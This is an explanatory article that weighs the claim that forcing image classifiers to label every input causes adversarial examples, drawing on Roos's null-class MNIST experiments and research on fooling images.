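# Forced classification of every input as an explanation for adversarial examples in image classifiers

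## What it means that a classifier assigns every image to a class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they are very accurate on ordinary pictures. But an attacker can usually make the network return a wrong label by changing a picture's pixels by amounts that a person would not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called these altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers still disagree about why they exist.

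A network with ten outputs for ten digits returns a digit for any image, including a photograph of a bus or a screen of static. In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) speculated that this forced choice is one cause of adversarial examples, alongside others. Real images take up very little of the space of possible images, yet the network divides all of that space among its classes, and the resulting borders can run close to real images in directions that mean nothing to a person. Roos compared the network with a child who has learned to tell squares from diamonds but, unlike a conventional network, can answer "neither" when shown a circle.

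### Images as points

Much of the relevant research uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Brightening one pixel a little moves the point a little along one axis. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, all possible images together fill a cube with sides of length 1. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10, another standard collection with ten classes, are points in 3,072 dimensions, and a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

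An 8-bit pixel can take 256 values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of MNIST size, which is more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Pixel values picked at random produce static, and the chance that a person would read the result as a digit is negligible. The empty regions of the cube are the parts whose images a person would assign to none of the classes. Natural images are usually assumed to lie on a thin, low-dimensional set inside the cube, called the data manifold.

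### From scores to a label

A neural network is a function. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe the standard kind as a sequence of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer of a classifier gives one raw score per class, the logit. For N classes with logits z_1 to z_N, the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

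p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N))

Each p_i is positive and together they add up to one. The program returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class c:

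L = −log p_c = −z_c + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N))

*The Z-loss* (2016) gives the derivatives of the softmax cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. The derivative is p_c − 1 for the correct logit, which is negative, and p_k for every other logit, which is positive, where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. Raising the correct logit or lowering any other therefore reduces the loss. The derivatives sum to zero, so the loss depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level.

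The reason is that softmax gives the same output when the same constant λ is added to every logit. The addition multiplies each exp(z_i) by exp(λ), and this factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, as *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves the converse, that adding anything other than a common constant changes the output. Training therefore does not push a network towards any systematic link between the content of an image and the overall height of its logits, as *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) states explicitly.

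Take a network with two classes and an input whose logits are −8 and −10. It is tempting to read this as "neither", since both scores are so low. But softmax gives the first class 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. It gives exactly the same 88% for logits of 8 and 6, or of 1,002 and 1,000. Only the gap of 2 counts. (Multiplying the logits is different: halve them to −4 and −5, and the 88% drops to 73%.)

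Softmax has no output that means "none". The closest is an even split, such as 10% for each of ten classes, but that is a poor substitute. A network with the classes 4 and 9 might return 50–50 both for a sloppy digit that could be either and for static, so the output would not distinguish the two cases. Picking the highest score also still yields a label unless the tie is exact.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, mention the traditional practice of adding one extra output with a constant score to represent inputs that belong to no class. With this output, shifting all the other logits by the same amount changes the probabilities. Suppose the constant is 0. If the other logits are −8 and −10, the extra output receives 99.96% of the probability. If both rise by 20, to 12 and 10, its share falls to less than a thousandth of a percent.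 The formula alone does not determine whether training makes these logits low in the empty regions.

### Decision regions

A class's decision region is the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to that class. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) state in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that if the classifier has an output for every point of the input space, the regions together cover the whole space and do not overlap. They therefore form a full partition, which Roos calls parcellation. This does not depend on training, so a network with random weights partitions the input space as completely as an accurate one.

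Regions meet at decision boundaries. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their logits are equal, z_i = z_j, although the label changes there only if no third class has a higher logit. With ten classes, the regions must take up a tenth of the cube's volume on average. Nothing else about the partition is fixed, so one class could take up nearly the whole cube and the other nine could share the rest.

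### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, though a person would still label it correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compare three precise definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In these definitions, f is the classifier, c gives the true label, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. Under the first, an attack succeeds when the classifier's label changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x); under the second, when the new label is wrong for the altered image, f(x′) ≠ c(x′); and under the third, when the new label is wrong for the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x). The three definitions are nearly equivalent if the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

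In this scheme c, like f, assigns every instance one of the listed labels. This does little harm near real images, but it matters in the empty regions, where f still assigns a label and c should assign none if it is to follow human judgement.

Researchers quantify "slightly" with a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change an attacker may make and is usually set per pixel value. The customary budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and 4/255 on ImageNet. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so people can still read them after much larger changes, and budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 are common. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves its point a distance of about 1.7, while two random points in the cube of possible images are typically about 22.6 apart.

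The simplest attack that uses the network's own derivatives is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculation can deliver its derivative with respect to each pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

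x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. One step is often enough to fool a classifier. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a maxout network, a type built from piecewise linear units, on 89.4% of the test images. The iterated form takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In its best-known version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker also moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

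Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can get around this restriction with a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on their own model and then trying them on the target.

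Adversarial examples made for one model fool others surprisingly often, but testing a model only on such transferred examples can badly understate how vulnerable it is. Szegedy and colleagues distorted MNIST digits until a small network with two hidden layers got every one of them wrong. A narrower network of the same design misclassified 20.3% of the same images, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) misclassified only 2.7%. Yet when they attacked this third model directly, they drove its accuracy to zero too, with distortions about a third larger than those used on the first network.

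The most demanding test of a defence is an adaptive attack, a white-box attack designed specifically for that defence. NIST describes earlier defences that seemed to work against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and cites one team whose adaptive attacks got past 13 published defences.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can search every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that every reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack. It reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy. The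 best defended models do far better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading scores on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a standard set of four attacks, as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Such models owe their robustness mainly to adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training images.

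### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the forced-choice explanation looks like this:

1. The classifier gives every possible input one of the training classes.
2. Training constrains those labels only near the training data.
3. The class regions therefore spread across the empty regions of the space.
4. Real images therefore lie close to the regions of wrong classes.
5. If the model could decline to answer, the problem would go away.

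Step 1 is true by construction for any network that picks the highest of N scores. The other four steps need evidence, and the inferences marked by "therefore" in steps 3 and 4 need more support than they may seem to.

Step 2, the claim that training constrains labels only near the data, has to be narrowed. The loss is a sum over training images, so no term in it involves static. But adversarial examples are also near the data, and there would be far fewer of them if training fixed the labels everywhere within a short distance of each training image. Szegedy and colleagues described the expectation that images close enough to a training image will share its label, and reported that it fails for deep networks. The narrower claim is that training constrains labels in the directions in which real images vary, and constrains them only loosely in the many other directions, even over short distances.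 This is plausible, but it is a claim about what networks learn and doesn't follow from the loss formula.

Step 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that the empty regions belong to some class, which follows directly from step 1. The argument requires the strong reading, that the regions of many classes extend through the empty space and come close to images of other classes. Step 1 does not guarantee this, because it would also hold if the classifier assigned all static to a single class.

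The move from step 3 to step 4 is probably the weakest part of the argument. If two small clusters of points sit at opposite ends of a room with a wall halfway between them, every point in the room is on one side or the other, yet neither cluster is near the wall. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) similarly defines a perfect classifier as one whose boundary runs exactly midway between two classes, and that classifier also assigns every input to a class. The leading networks on RobustBench have no option to decline either, yet they still label most attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network labels none of them correctly. Classifiers that assign every input to a class can therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. If forced classification contributes to adversarial examples, something else must bring the boundaries close to the images. Candidates include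 the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, which Goodfellow and colleagues regard as the primary cause.

As for step 5, a network with an extra output for "none", a null class, still partitions the input space, but into N + 1 regions instead of N. If developers train the null class on examples, like the other classes, then step 2 applies to it too, and how well its region is placed depends on the examples they choose. For the remedy to work, that region has to closely surround the images of each class, separating them from the regions of the other classes.

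The idea that the problem would "go away" is also somewhat ambiguous. If an attacker alters an image of a 4 and the model returns "none", the model has not mistaken the 4 for a 9. But a person can still see a 4, and the answer counts as a failure under the usual definition of robust accuracy. Roos considers such refusals acceptable for some applications. These might include systems that pass rejected images to a human, but probably not cars that have to recognise stop signs.

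### Forced labels and confident labels

All five steps concern labels, not confidence. In a ten-class softmax the top probability is always at least 10%, but the forced choice does not require it to be higher. A network could label static as a 5 with a probability of 10.1%, and anyone who ignored answers below, say, 80% would never see the mistake.

A classifier that must assign every image to a class can still have low confidence in its answer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, on MNIST using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Its confidence could fall that low because its outputs do not have to add up to one, whereas the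 highest output of a ten-class softmax is always at least 10%. Under the same attack, a maxout network had an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Both networks had to name a digit, so the forced choice alone does not explain the maxout network's high confidence.

The simplest way to let an ordinary classifier decline an input is to set a threshold on its confidence. This would have worked well for the RBF network, but it can fail for a softmax network. In the worked example above, logits of −8 and −10 give a confidence well above an 80% threshold, no matter how unusual such low scores are for that network.

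The newest version of the argument uses confidence instead of labels alone. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above a threshold, normally 0.9. They propose that these sets fill so much of the input space that any image lies very close to every one of them, which is a stronger form of steps 3 and 4. But an input whose top probability is 0.6 has a label and belongs to no perceptual manifold, so a network could satisfy step 1 completely and still leave nearly the whole cube outside all of them. If the manifolds turn out to be huge, that is a finding about trained networks that does not follow from forced classification alone.

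The effect of the threshold also differs between networks. Salvatore and colleagues report that confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images is often 95% or more for ordinary networks and 60 to 70% for robust ones. At a threshold of 0.9, many real photographs of cats will fall outside a robust network's perceptual manifold for "cat".

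## The three-pixel example and the null class for handwritten digits

Roos tested his explanation on a toy task with three-pixel images and then on MNIST. In *Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks*, his summary of the study for the website Towards Data Science, he also conjectures that the problem gets worse as the number of dimensions in the input space increases.

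### Earlier versions of the claim

Much of Roos's argument was in print before 2020, though mostly to explain mistakes other than those caused by adversarial examples. The remedy is older than the term "adversarial example". In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) included worthless images in a digit reader's training so that it would reject bad inputs more reliably.

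*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) blamed the fixed list of classes for fooling images, which look like nothing in particular to a person but get a confident label from a network. The paper replaced the softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output. For each class, OpenMax stores the average logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. For a new image, it measures how far the logits are from the stored average of the highest-scoring class. If the distance is extreme compared with that class's training images, OpenMax moves probability from the class to "unknown". The idea is that a real hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and large fish, while a fooling image built to be classified as a hammerhead usually raises only the hammerhead score.

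Bendale and Boult considered adversarial images a different problem from fooling images. A fooling image is far from all the training data, while an adversarial image is close to a training image in pixel space but gets the wrong label. OpenMax could still reject some adversarial images, such as a hammerhead altered to be classified as a "scuba diver", because its secondary scores didn't match the usual pattern for a scuba diver. They expected the method to fail if the attacker chose a great white shark as the target instead, because the two sharks have similar patterns. They left adversarial images out of their experiments because they thought the results would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they picked.

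*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) states the geometric complaint most clearly. It says that ordinary networks separate classes well but fail to confine each class to the area that its examples cover. It argues that this failure explains both the existence of fooling images and the difficulty of adding new classes to a trained network.

Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, called the same fault overgeneralization and traced it to the division of the entire input space among the classes. A linear classifier trained only on the digits 0 and 6 has to classify a 9 as one or the other, and in Spigler's example it classifies the 9 as a 6. He also trained a network on points from three thin rings in a plane. The network learned to tell the rings apart but also divided the rest of the plane among them, including the holes in the middle.

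Spigler considered training on negative examples as a fix, but thought it would help only partly. The possible negatives are unlimited, so nobody can collect enough of them to represent everything that belongs to no class, and a developer may not even know what kinds to expect. This objection applies to any null class, unless a few kinds of manufactured negatives turn out to be enough to represent all the others.

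*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) gives two reasons why classifiers get adversarial examples wrong. If an input is far from the data manifold, such as an image with no digit in it, the classifier errs because it has no option to reject. If the input is close to the manifold, the classifier errs because it generalises poorly just outside it. On this account, the forced choice explains only the errors on distant inputs. But adversarial examples became famous because of errors on nearby inputs, such as a 4 with a faint speckle over it, and Roos's argument needs the forced choice to explain those as well.

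Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, suggest that small perturbations work partly because the classifier has "limited options". They argue that a network learns both what a cat is and what is not a cat. A successful perturbation adds enough evidence of "not a cat" to eliminate the right answer, and the network then returns whichever class remains, because it has no category for exceptions. They add that the classifier behaves as though its function had a meaningful value at every point of the input space, and that its boundaries become deformed as it covers the whole space smoothly. To illustrate this, they gave AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, hybrid pictures that combined the coarse shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and it had to choose one of its 1,000 classes for each.

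They then gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an extra category for random noise and tested it on the ordinary test photographs. One set of comparisons used twelve selections of the training images, with five noise images for every photograph. Accuracy rose for eleven selections and fell slightly for the other. The largest gain was from 60.5% to 65.1%, but several were under one percentage point, and the benefit tended to shrink as the number of photographs grew. Fan and Yezzi attribute the gains to the noise pushing each class's boundary inwards, towards the centre of the class. Accuracy dropped when they instead filled the extra category with images of a single solid colour or a mixture of several types of noise.

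None of this tested whether the noise category protects against attacks. Fan and Yezzi used attacks only to test the effect of removing training images that a classifier kept getting wrong. Removing them raised accuracy under attack from 39.0% to 48.5% at ε = 0.01 after 50 passes through the training data, and made practically no difference at ε = 0.3. In the shorter workshop version, which has the same title, Fan and Yezzi (2019) also separate the two results, attributing higher accuracy to the noise category and greater robustness to the removal of misleading images.

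### Three pixels

The whole input space of a three-pixel image is a cube, so one can draw it. In Roos's toy task, each image is a row of three pixels containing an up ramp or a down ramp. A ramp is a pair of neighbouring pixels whose brightness increases (up) or decreases (down) from left to right. It can occupy the first two pixels or the last two, and its position does not affect its class. This gives four prototypes, two for each class. Roos added noise, which spread each prototype from a point into a small region of the cube. The two regions of a class don't touch.

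Roos trained a small convolutional network (the standard type for images, which applies the same small filters at every position) to tell the ramps apart, then recorded the labels it gave to inputs from all over the cube. The two decision regions filled the cube because the network had to assign every input to one of the two classes. Each was far larger than the regions that contained real examples of its class.

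For the second network, he added a third output for the null class and replaced half the training samples with uniform noise, in which each of the three pixels was equally likely to have any brightness. The regions classified as the two ramps shrank considerably, and most of the space they lost went to the null class.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let p(x) be the density of real objects at a point x, on a scale where noise spread evenly over the cube has density 1. When half the training samples are noise, the lowest possible cross-entropy belongs to a network that gives the null class the probability

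P(null | x) = 1 / (1 + p(x))

Suppose the ramps fill a twentieth of the cube evenly. Then p is 20 inside their regions, where the null class gets a probability of 1/21, or a little under 5%, and zero everywhere else, where the null class gets a probability of 1. Some noise samples will land inside the ramps' regions and carry a misleading null label, but real ramps outnumber them there by 20 to 1. An ideal network trained this way would therefore reject an input wherever real objects are rarer than noise, which is very close to what "none of the above" should mean.

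The toy task is good evidence that an ordinary classifier's regions extend far beyond its training data and that null samples can shrink them. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Roos writes that it is "not difficult to imagine" a little noise pushing a real object over a boundary, but the pictures of the cube do not show how much noise this would take.

Once the regions shrink, the border between "up ramp" and "null" fits closely around the up ramps, so it will often be nearer to them than the old border between "up ramp" and "down ramp" was. A smaller change to a real object can then change its label, but it takes a larger change to get it labeled as the wrong kind of object. Whether this makes the classifier more robust depends on whether "null" is an acceptable answer for a real object.

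It is unclear whether the three-pixel results carry over to 784 pixels, because noise samples cover the larger space far more thinly. For an image somewhere in the middle of the cube, a noise sample has a 0.2 chance of falling within 0.1 of the image's value at any given pixel. With three pixels, the chance of being that close in every pixel is 0.2³ = 0.008, or one in 125, so a few thousand samples cover the cube thoroughly. With 784 pixels, the chance is 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about one in 10⁵⁴⁸. The formula above still describes the ideal network, but the training samples are now far too sparse to determine it.

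### Eleven outputs for ten digits

For the MNIST study Roos used convolutional networks with eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for the null class. He made three kinds of null image:

- uniform noise, as in the toy task;
- averages of digit images, which look like several digits printed faintly over one another;
- digit images cut into square tiles and put back together in a shuffled order.

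Filling the null class with noise is the direct extension of the toy method, but it has a serious weakness on MNIST. Nearly all the pixels of a real digit are close to 0 or 1, and the mean squared difference between a uniformly random pixel and either value is 1/3. Noise images are therefore about √(784/3) ≈ 16 units away from any digit, with very little variation. A perturbation of 0.1 per pixel moves an image by at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A network could put the border of the null class almost anywhere between these distances and still classify every digit and noise image correctly in training, so training on noise alone does little to tighten the border.

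The other two kinds are much more like digits. A shuffled image keeps the black background and white strokes of the original, and the shapes inside each tile are intact, but the tiles are in the wrong places. To reject it, a network has to use how the parts of a digit fit together and can't rely on detecting a familiar curve. An averaged image keeps the strokes in place but mixes the evidence for different digits.

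Roos trained a null model for each of the seven possible combinations of three kinds of null image, plus a baseline trained without null images. He repeated the training with 30 random seeds so that the results would not depend on a single run. For each seed, he used the fast gradient sign method to make 1,000 adversarial images against the baseline, using the smallest ε that changed the baseline's classification, and then tested the null models on them. In a further test, he varied ε from 0 to 1.

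The null models' accuracy stayed near 99% on unaltered test digits, so they were not rejecting everything. The best of them assigned the null class to nearly all the adversarial images that the baseline had classified as a wrong digit.

According to Roos's summary in Towards Data Science, models trained with averaged digits as null images made few mistakes on slightly perturbed images, which they mostly rejected, while models trained with shuffled tiles as null images did well on heavily perturbed ones. Models trained on both rarely output a wrong digit at any value of ε.

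Averaged digits were the most important of the three because results at small ε matter most. An image with a large perturbation may no longer be an adversarial example in any useful sense. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then recover the digit. At ε = 1, an attacker can replace the image with any other. "Null" may well be the right answer for such images, but giving it doesn't show how a classifier handles the small changes that first made people worry about these attacks.

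Roos explains their importance by picturing the input space as a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in 784 dimensions. Because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, the digits sit close to its corners. Shuffling the tiles of a digit only rearranges its pixels, so the shuffled image is close to a corner too, though a different one. Averaging two digits gives a point farther inside the cube. Suppose a 4 and a 9 differ in 100 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. The two points are √100 = 10 units apart, and their average is the midpoint of the line between them, 5 units from each. An ordinary network has to put a boundary between 4 and 9 somewhere along that line. If training puts a null region in the middle, gradually changing the 4 into the 9 along the line makes the network output "null" before it outputs "9".

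The same geometry may explain why shuffled tiles work at large ε. A small step moves an image off its corner and into the interior, where the averaged digits are. A very large step pushes many pixels to black or white again, so the image ends up near a different corner, and shuffled tiles are the null images near such corners.

This account is plausible, but the straight line between two digits is only one direction in a 784-dimensional space, and an attacker need not follow it. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, including hundreds of background pixels that are black in both the 4 and the 9, so it moves the image off the line between them. Training on averaged digits as null images protects against this only if the network generalises to regions where it saw no null images.

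### The baseline's unused output

The most informative part of the design is that the baseline also had the eleventh output. Its architecture therefore didn't force it to classify every image as a digit, yet Roos never saw it classify any image, adversarial or not, as "null".

This is because the cross-entropy loss falls when a network lowers the logit of any wrong class. The baseline was trained only on digits, so "null" was always a wrong answer and every image pushed the null logit down. The logit could have stayed high in the regions without training data, but the network evidently generalised the low values to those regions too.

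The baseline and null models had the same outputs, so the difference between them must come from the null images. Taken literally, this counts against blaming the forced choice, because the baseline was free to decline and remained just as easy to attack. Roos could fairly reply that the baseline never used this option, so it was still effectively forced to choose a digit, and the digit classes still divided up the whole space. But then the cause is the training data, and the extra output only lets the network use what it learns from the null images.

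The opposite control, a network with ten outputs trained on the same null images, would also be useful. The developer could set the target for each null image to 10% for every digit and count a nearly even split as a refusal. Neither the baseline nor any of the seven null models settles whether the eleventh output is necessary. It would be unnecessary if the ten-output network did as well as the null models. A much worse result would strengthen the case that lacking an option to refuse matters in itself.

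### Attacks borrowed from the baseline

The null models' results also depend on how Roos attacked them. He made every adversarial image with a single gradient step computed on the baseline model, so the test simulated a transfer attack by someone unaware of the null class.

This favours the null models in two ways. First, the smallest successful ε puts an image only just past the baseline's boundary. Another network's boundaries will be in slightly different places, so it may handle the image better for reasons unrelated to null images. This cannot be the main explanation, since the null models mostly classified the images as "null" instead of recovering the right digit. Second, and more importantly, the attack used the baseline's gradients, so it was not designed to avoid the null region. Someone attacking a null model directly would look for a change that raises the score of a wrong digit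 while keeping the null score low.

MagNet, Meng and Chen's defence from the same period, used detectors to reject any image too far from the data manifold and a network to move the remaining images back towards it. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet classified more than 99% of the adversarial images correctly on MNIST for nine of the ten attacks they considered. When Meng and Chen attacked their own image-correcting network, every adversarial image got past the defence. They thought white-box attacks were too hard to stop, so they proposed hiding part of the defence by picking at random from a set of such networks. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes how an attacker can get around this by training a private copy of the whole defence, attacking the copy, and sending the resulting images to the real one.

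That is still a transfer attack, since the attacker never sees the defender's actual weights, but it is much stronger because the copy includes the defence. Roos transferred his attacks from a network without a defence, which is a weaker test. His results don't show how well the null models would resist the stronger attack, though *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense* reports that adding a "none of the above" output is not enough by itself against attacks adapted to it.

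It is also unclear what the null models learned to reject. An untouched MNIST digit has clean white strokes on a solid black background. One step of the fast gradient sign method leaves a speckle of nearly uniform strength across the picture, which no real digit in the collection has. A network could reject these images just by detecting that they aren't cleanly black and white, without having learned anything about the shape of a 4. Training on averaged digits, which have grey strokes, could teach it to do this. Adding random speckle of the same strength to untouched digits would test this explanation. If the network rejected those images just as often, it would be responding to the speckle rather than to the attack.

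The results at moderate ε fit this suspicion but don't prove it. The best null models rejected nearly all images with perturbations above 0.1, including many that people can read easily. These models look excellent if only wrong digits count as failures, but their robust accuracy, which counts only correct digits as successes, would be close to zero at the customary budgets of 0.25 and 0.3, even against the mild attack that Roos used.

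Roos writes that his null models "trade misclassifications for null classifications", and he accepts the trade where a wrong label could be disastrous. He also acknowledges that researchers generally consider MNIST an easy benchmark, and that analysis-by-synthesis models, which classify a digit by trying to reproduce it, had arguably already solved the problem there. He thought such models needed too much computation to handle realistic photographs on 2020 hardware, whereas a null class adds almost no computation to running a network. He proposed training on both null images and corrupted images that keep their correct labels, to produce a model that resists attacks but can still read a slightly damaged digit.

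## Noise and unrecognisable images that receive confident labels

Step 3 of the argument is that the class regions spread across the empty parts of the input space. On the weak reading, this only means that every piece of static gets some label, which needs no experiment to show. On the strong reading, many different classes extend into the empty space. One way to test this is to search that space for images that a network assigns to each class in turn.

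### Evolved images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) ran this search on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. Its evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image of every class for which the network gives it a higher probability. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

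Nguyen and his co-authors represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently, so the results look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures on a website called Picbreeder, and Nguyen's team had hoped their images would be recognisable too.

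On MNIST, both encodings produced images that look nothing like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence for real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold would be of little use in telling those photographs from the indirectly encoded images.

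The low confidence for static is due more to the search than to the network. When Nguyen and colleagues instead followed the gradient of a class's probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, they reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the direct-encoding search on AlexNet with about six times as many trials per class, and the median confidence rose from 25.89% to 99.91%.

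Gupta and colleagues also tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image. Each trial sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level and keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable. After 50,000 trials per class, the median confidence was 98.02% for ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, with 1.25% of the pixels changed. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, it was 99.61% with 3.62% changed. The search found a fooling image for 96% of the classes on ResNet-50 and for all 1,000 on ViT-B/16.

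This is good evidence for part of the strong reading. For nearly every class, there are almost entirely black images that the classifier confidently assigns to it, so the empty space there is divided among many classes rather than just one or two.

The evolved images also bear on step 2, the claim that training constrains labels only near the training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved indirectly encoded images to get confident labels from one network, then ran the other on them. The two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, and the two MNIST networks to 46.0%. If labels far from the training data were accidents of a particular training run, we would expect agreement nearer to 0.1% and 10% respectively. About a fifth of the images kept their label even between AlexNet and GoogLeNet,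 which have different designs. Training evidently influences labels far from the data, because the network applies what it has learned about orange shapes or red stitching wherever these occur.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the images in almost the same way Roos later did. Their networks are discriminative models, which learn only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. Such a model may give a class a region much larger than the area its examples occupy, and an image deep inside that region can get a confident label without resembling any of the examples. A generative model would also estimate p(x), how probable the image itself is, and could discount the label when p(x) is low. Roos's null class is an easier way to estimate something similar. When the null examples are evenly spread noise, the ideal null output is 1/(1 + p(x)), which depends only on how common real objects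 are at x.

Generative models can also be fooled, however. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the MP-DBM, a generative model with an error rate of 0.88% on MNIST digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial images at ε = 0.25. They did not use its estimate of p(x) to reject images, so the experiment did not test Nguyen's proposal.

### Whether the images are really empty

An image belongs to an empty region only if a person would assign it to none of the classes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether fooling images meet this condition. They showed people 48 of the indirectly encoded images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed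 with the network more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results. The 88% included everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images. Average agreement was about 10%, against 2% for random guessing, and no participant matched the network on even half the images. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, did look like their class, but many others shared only a colour or a curve with it. When Dujmović and colleagues offered three rival labels that fitted the same colours and shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. Agreement was at chance for the static-like MNIST images and for static that they made to fool ImageNet networks.

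So a few of the evolved images are not empty in the required sense, but most probably are. The participants also had to pick from a fixed list with no "none of these" option, so someone who prefers "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a yellow blob hasn't claimed it is a bagel. People also labelled these images when forced to choose, but their answers were usually spread over many labels, while the network put more than 99% of its probability on one.

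### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix this by putting the fooling images into a new class and training another network on the enlarged dataset. They evolved new images against that network, which makes this a harder test than Roos's.

On MNIST the remedy failed. The training set began with 6,000 fooling images and gained 1,000 more in each round, until fifteen networks had been trained. The median confidence of the newly evolved images dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was above 97% for all the others. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the median was 99.15%.

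Adding a class of fooling images worked much better on ImageNet. This 1,001st class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. An added class of ordinary size gave no such protection.

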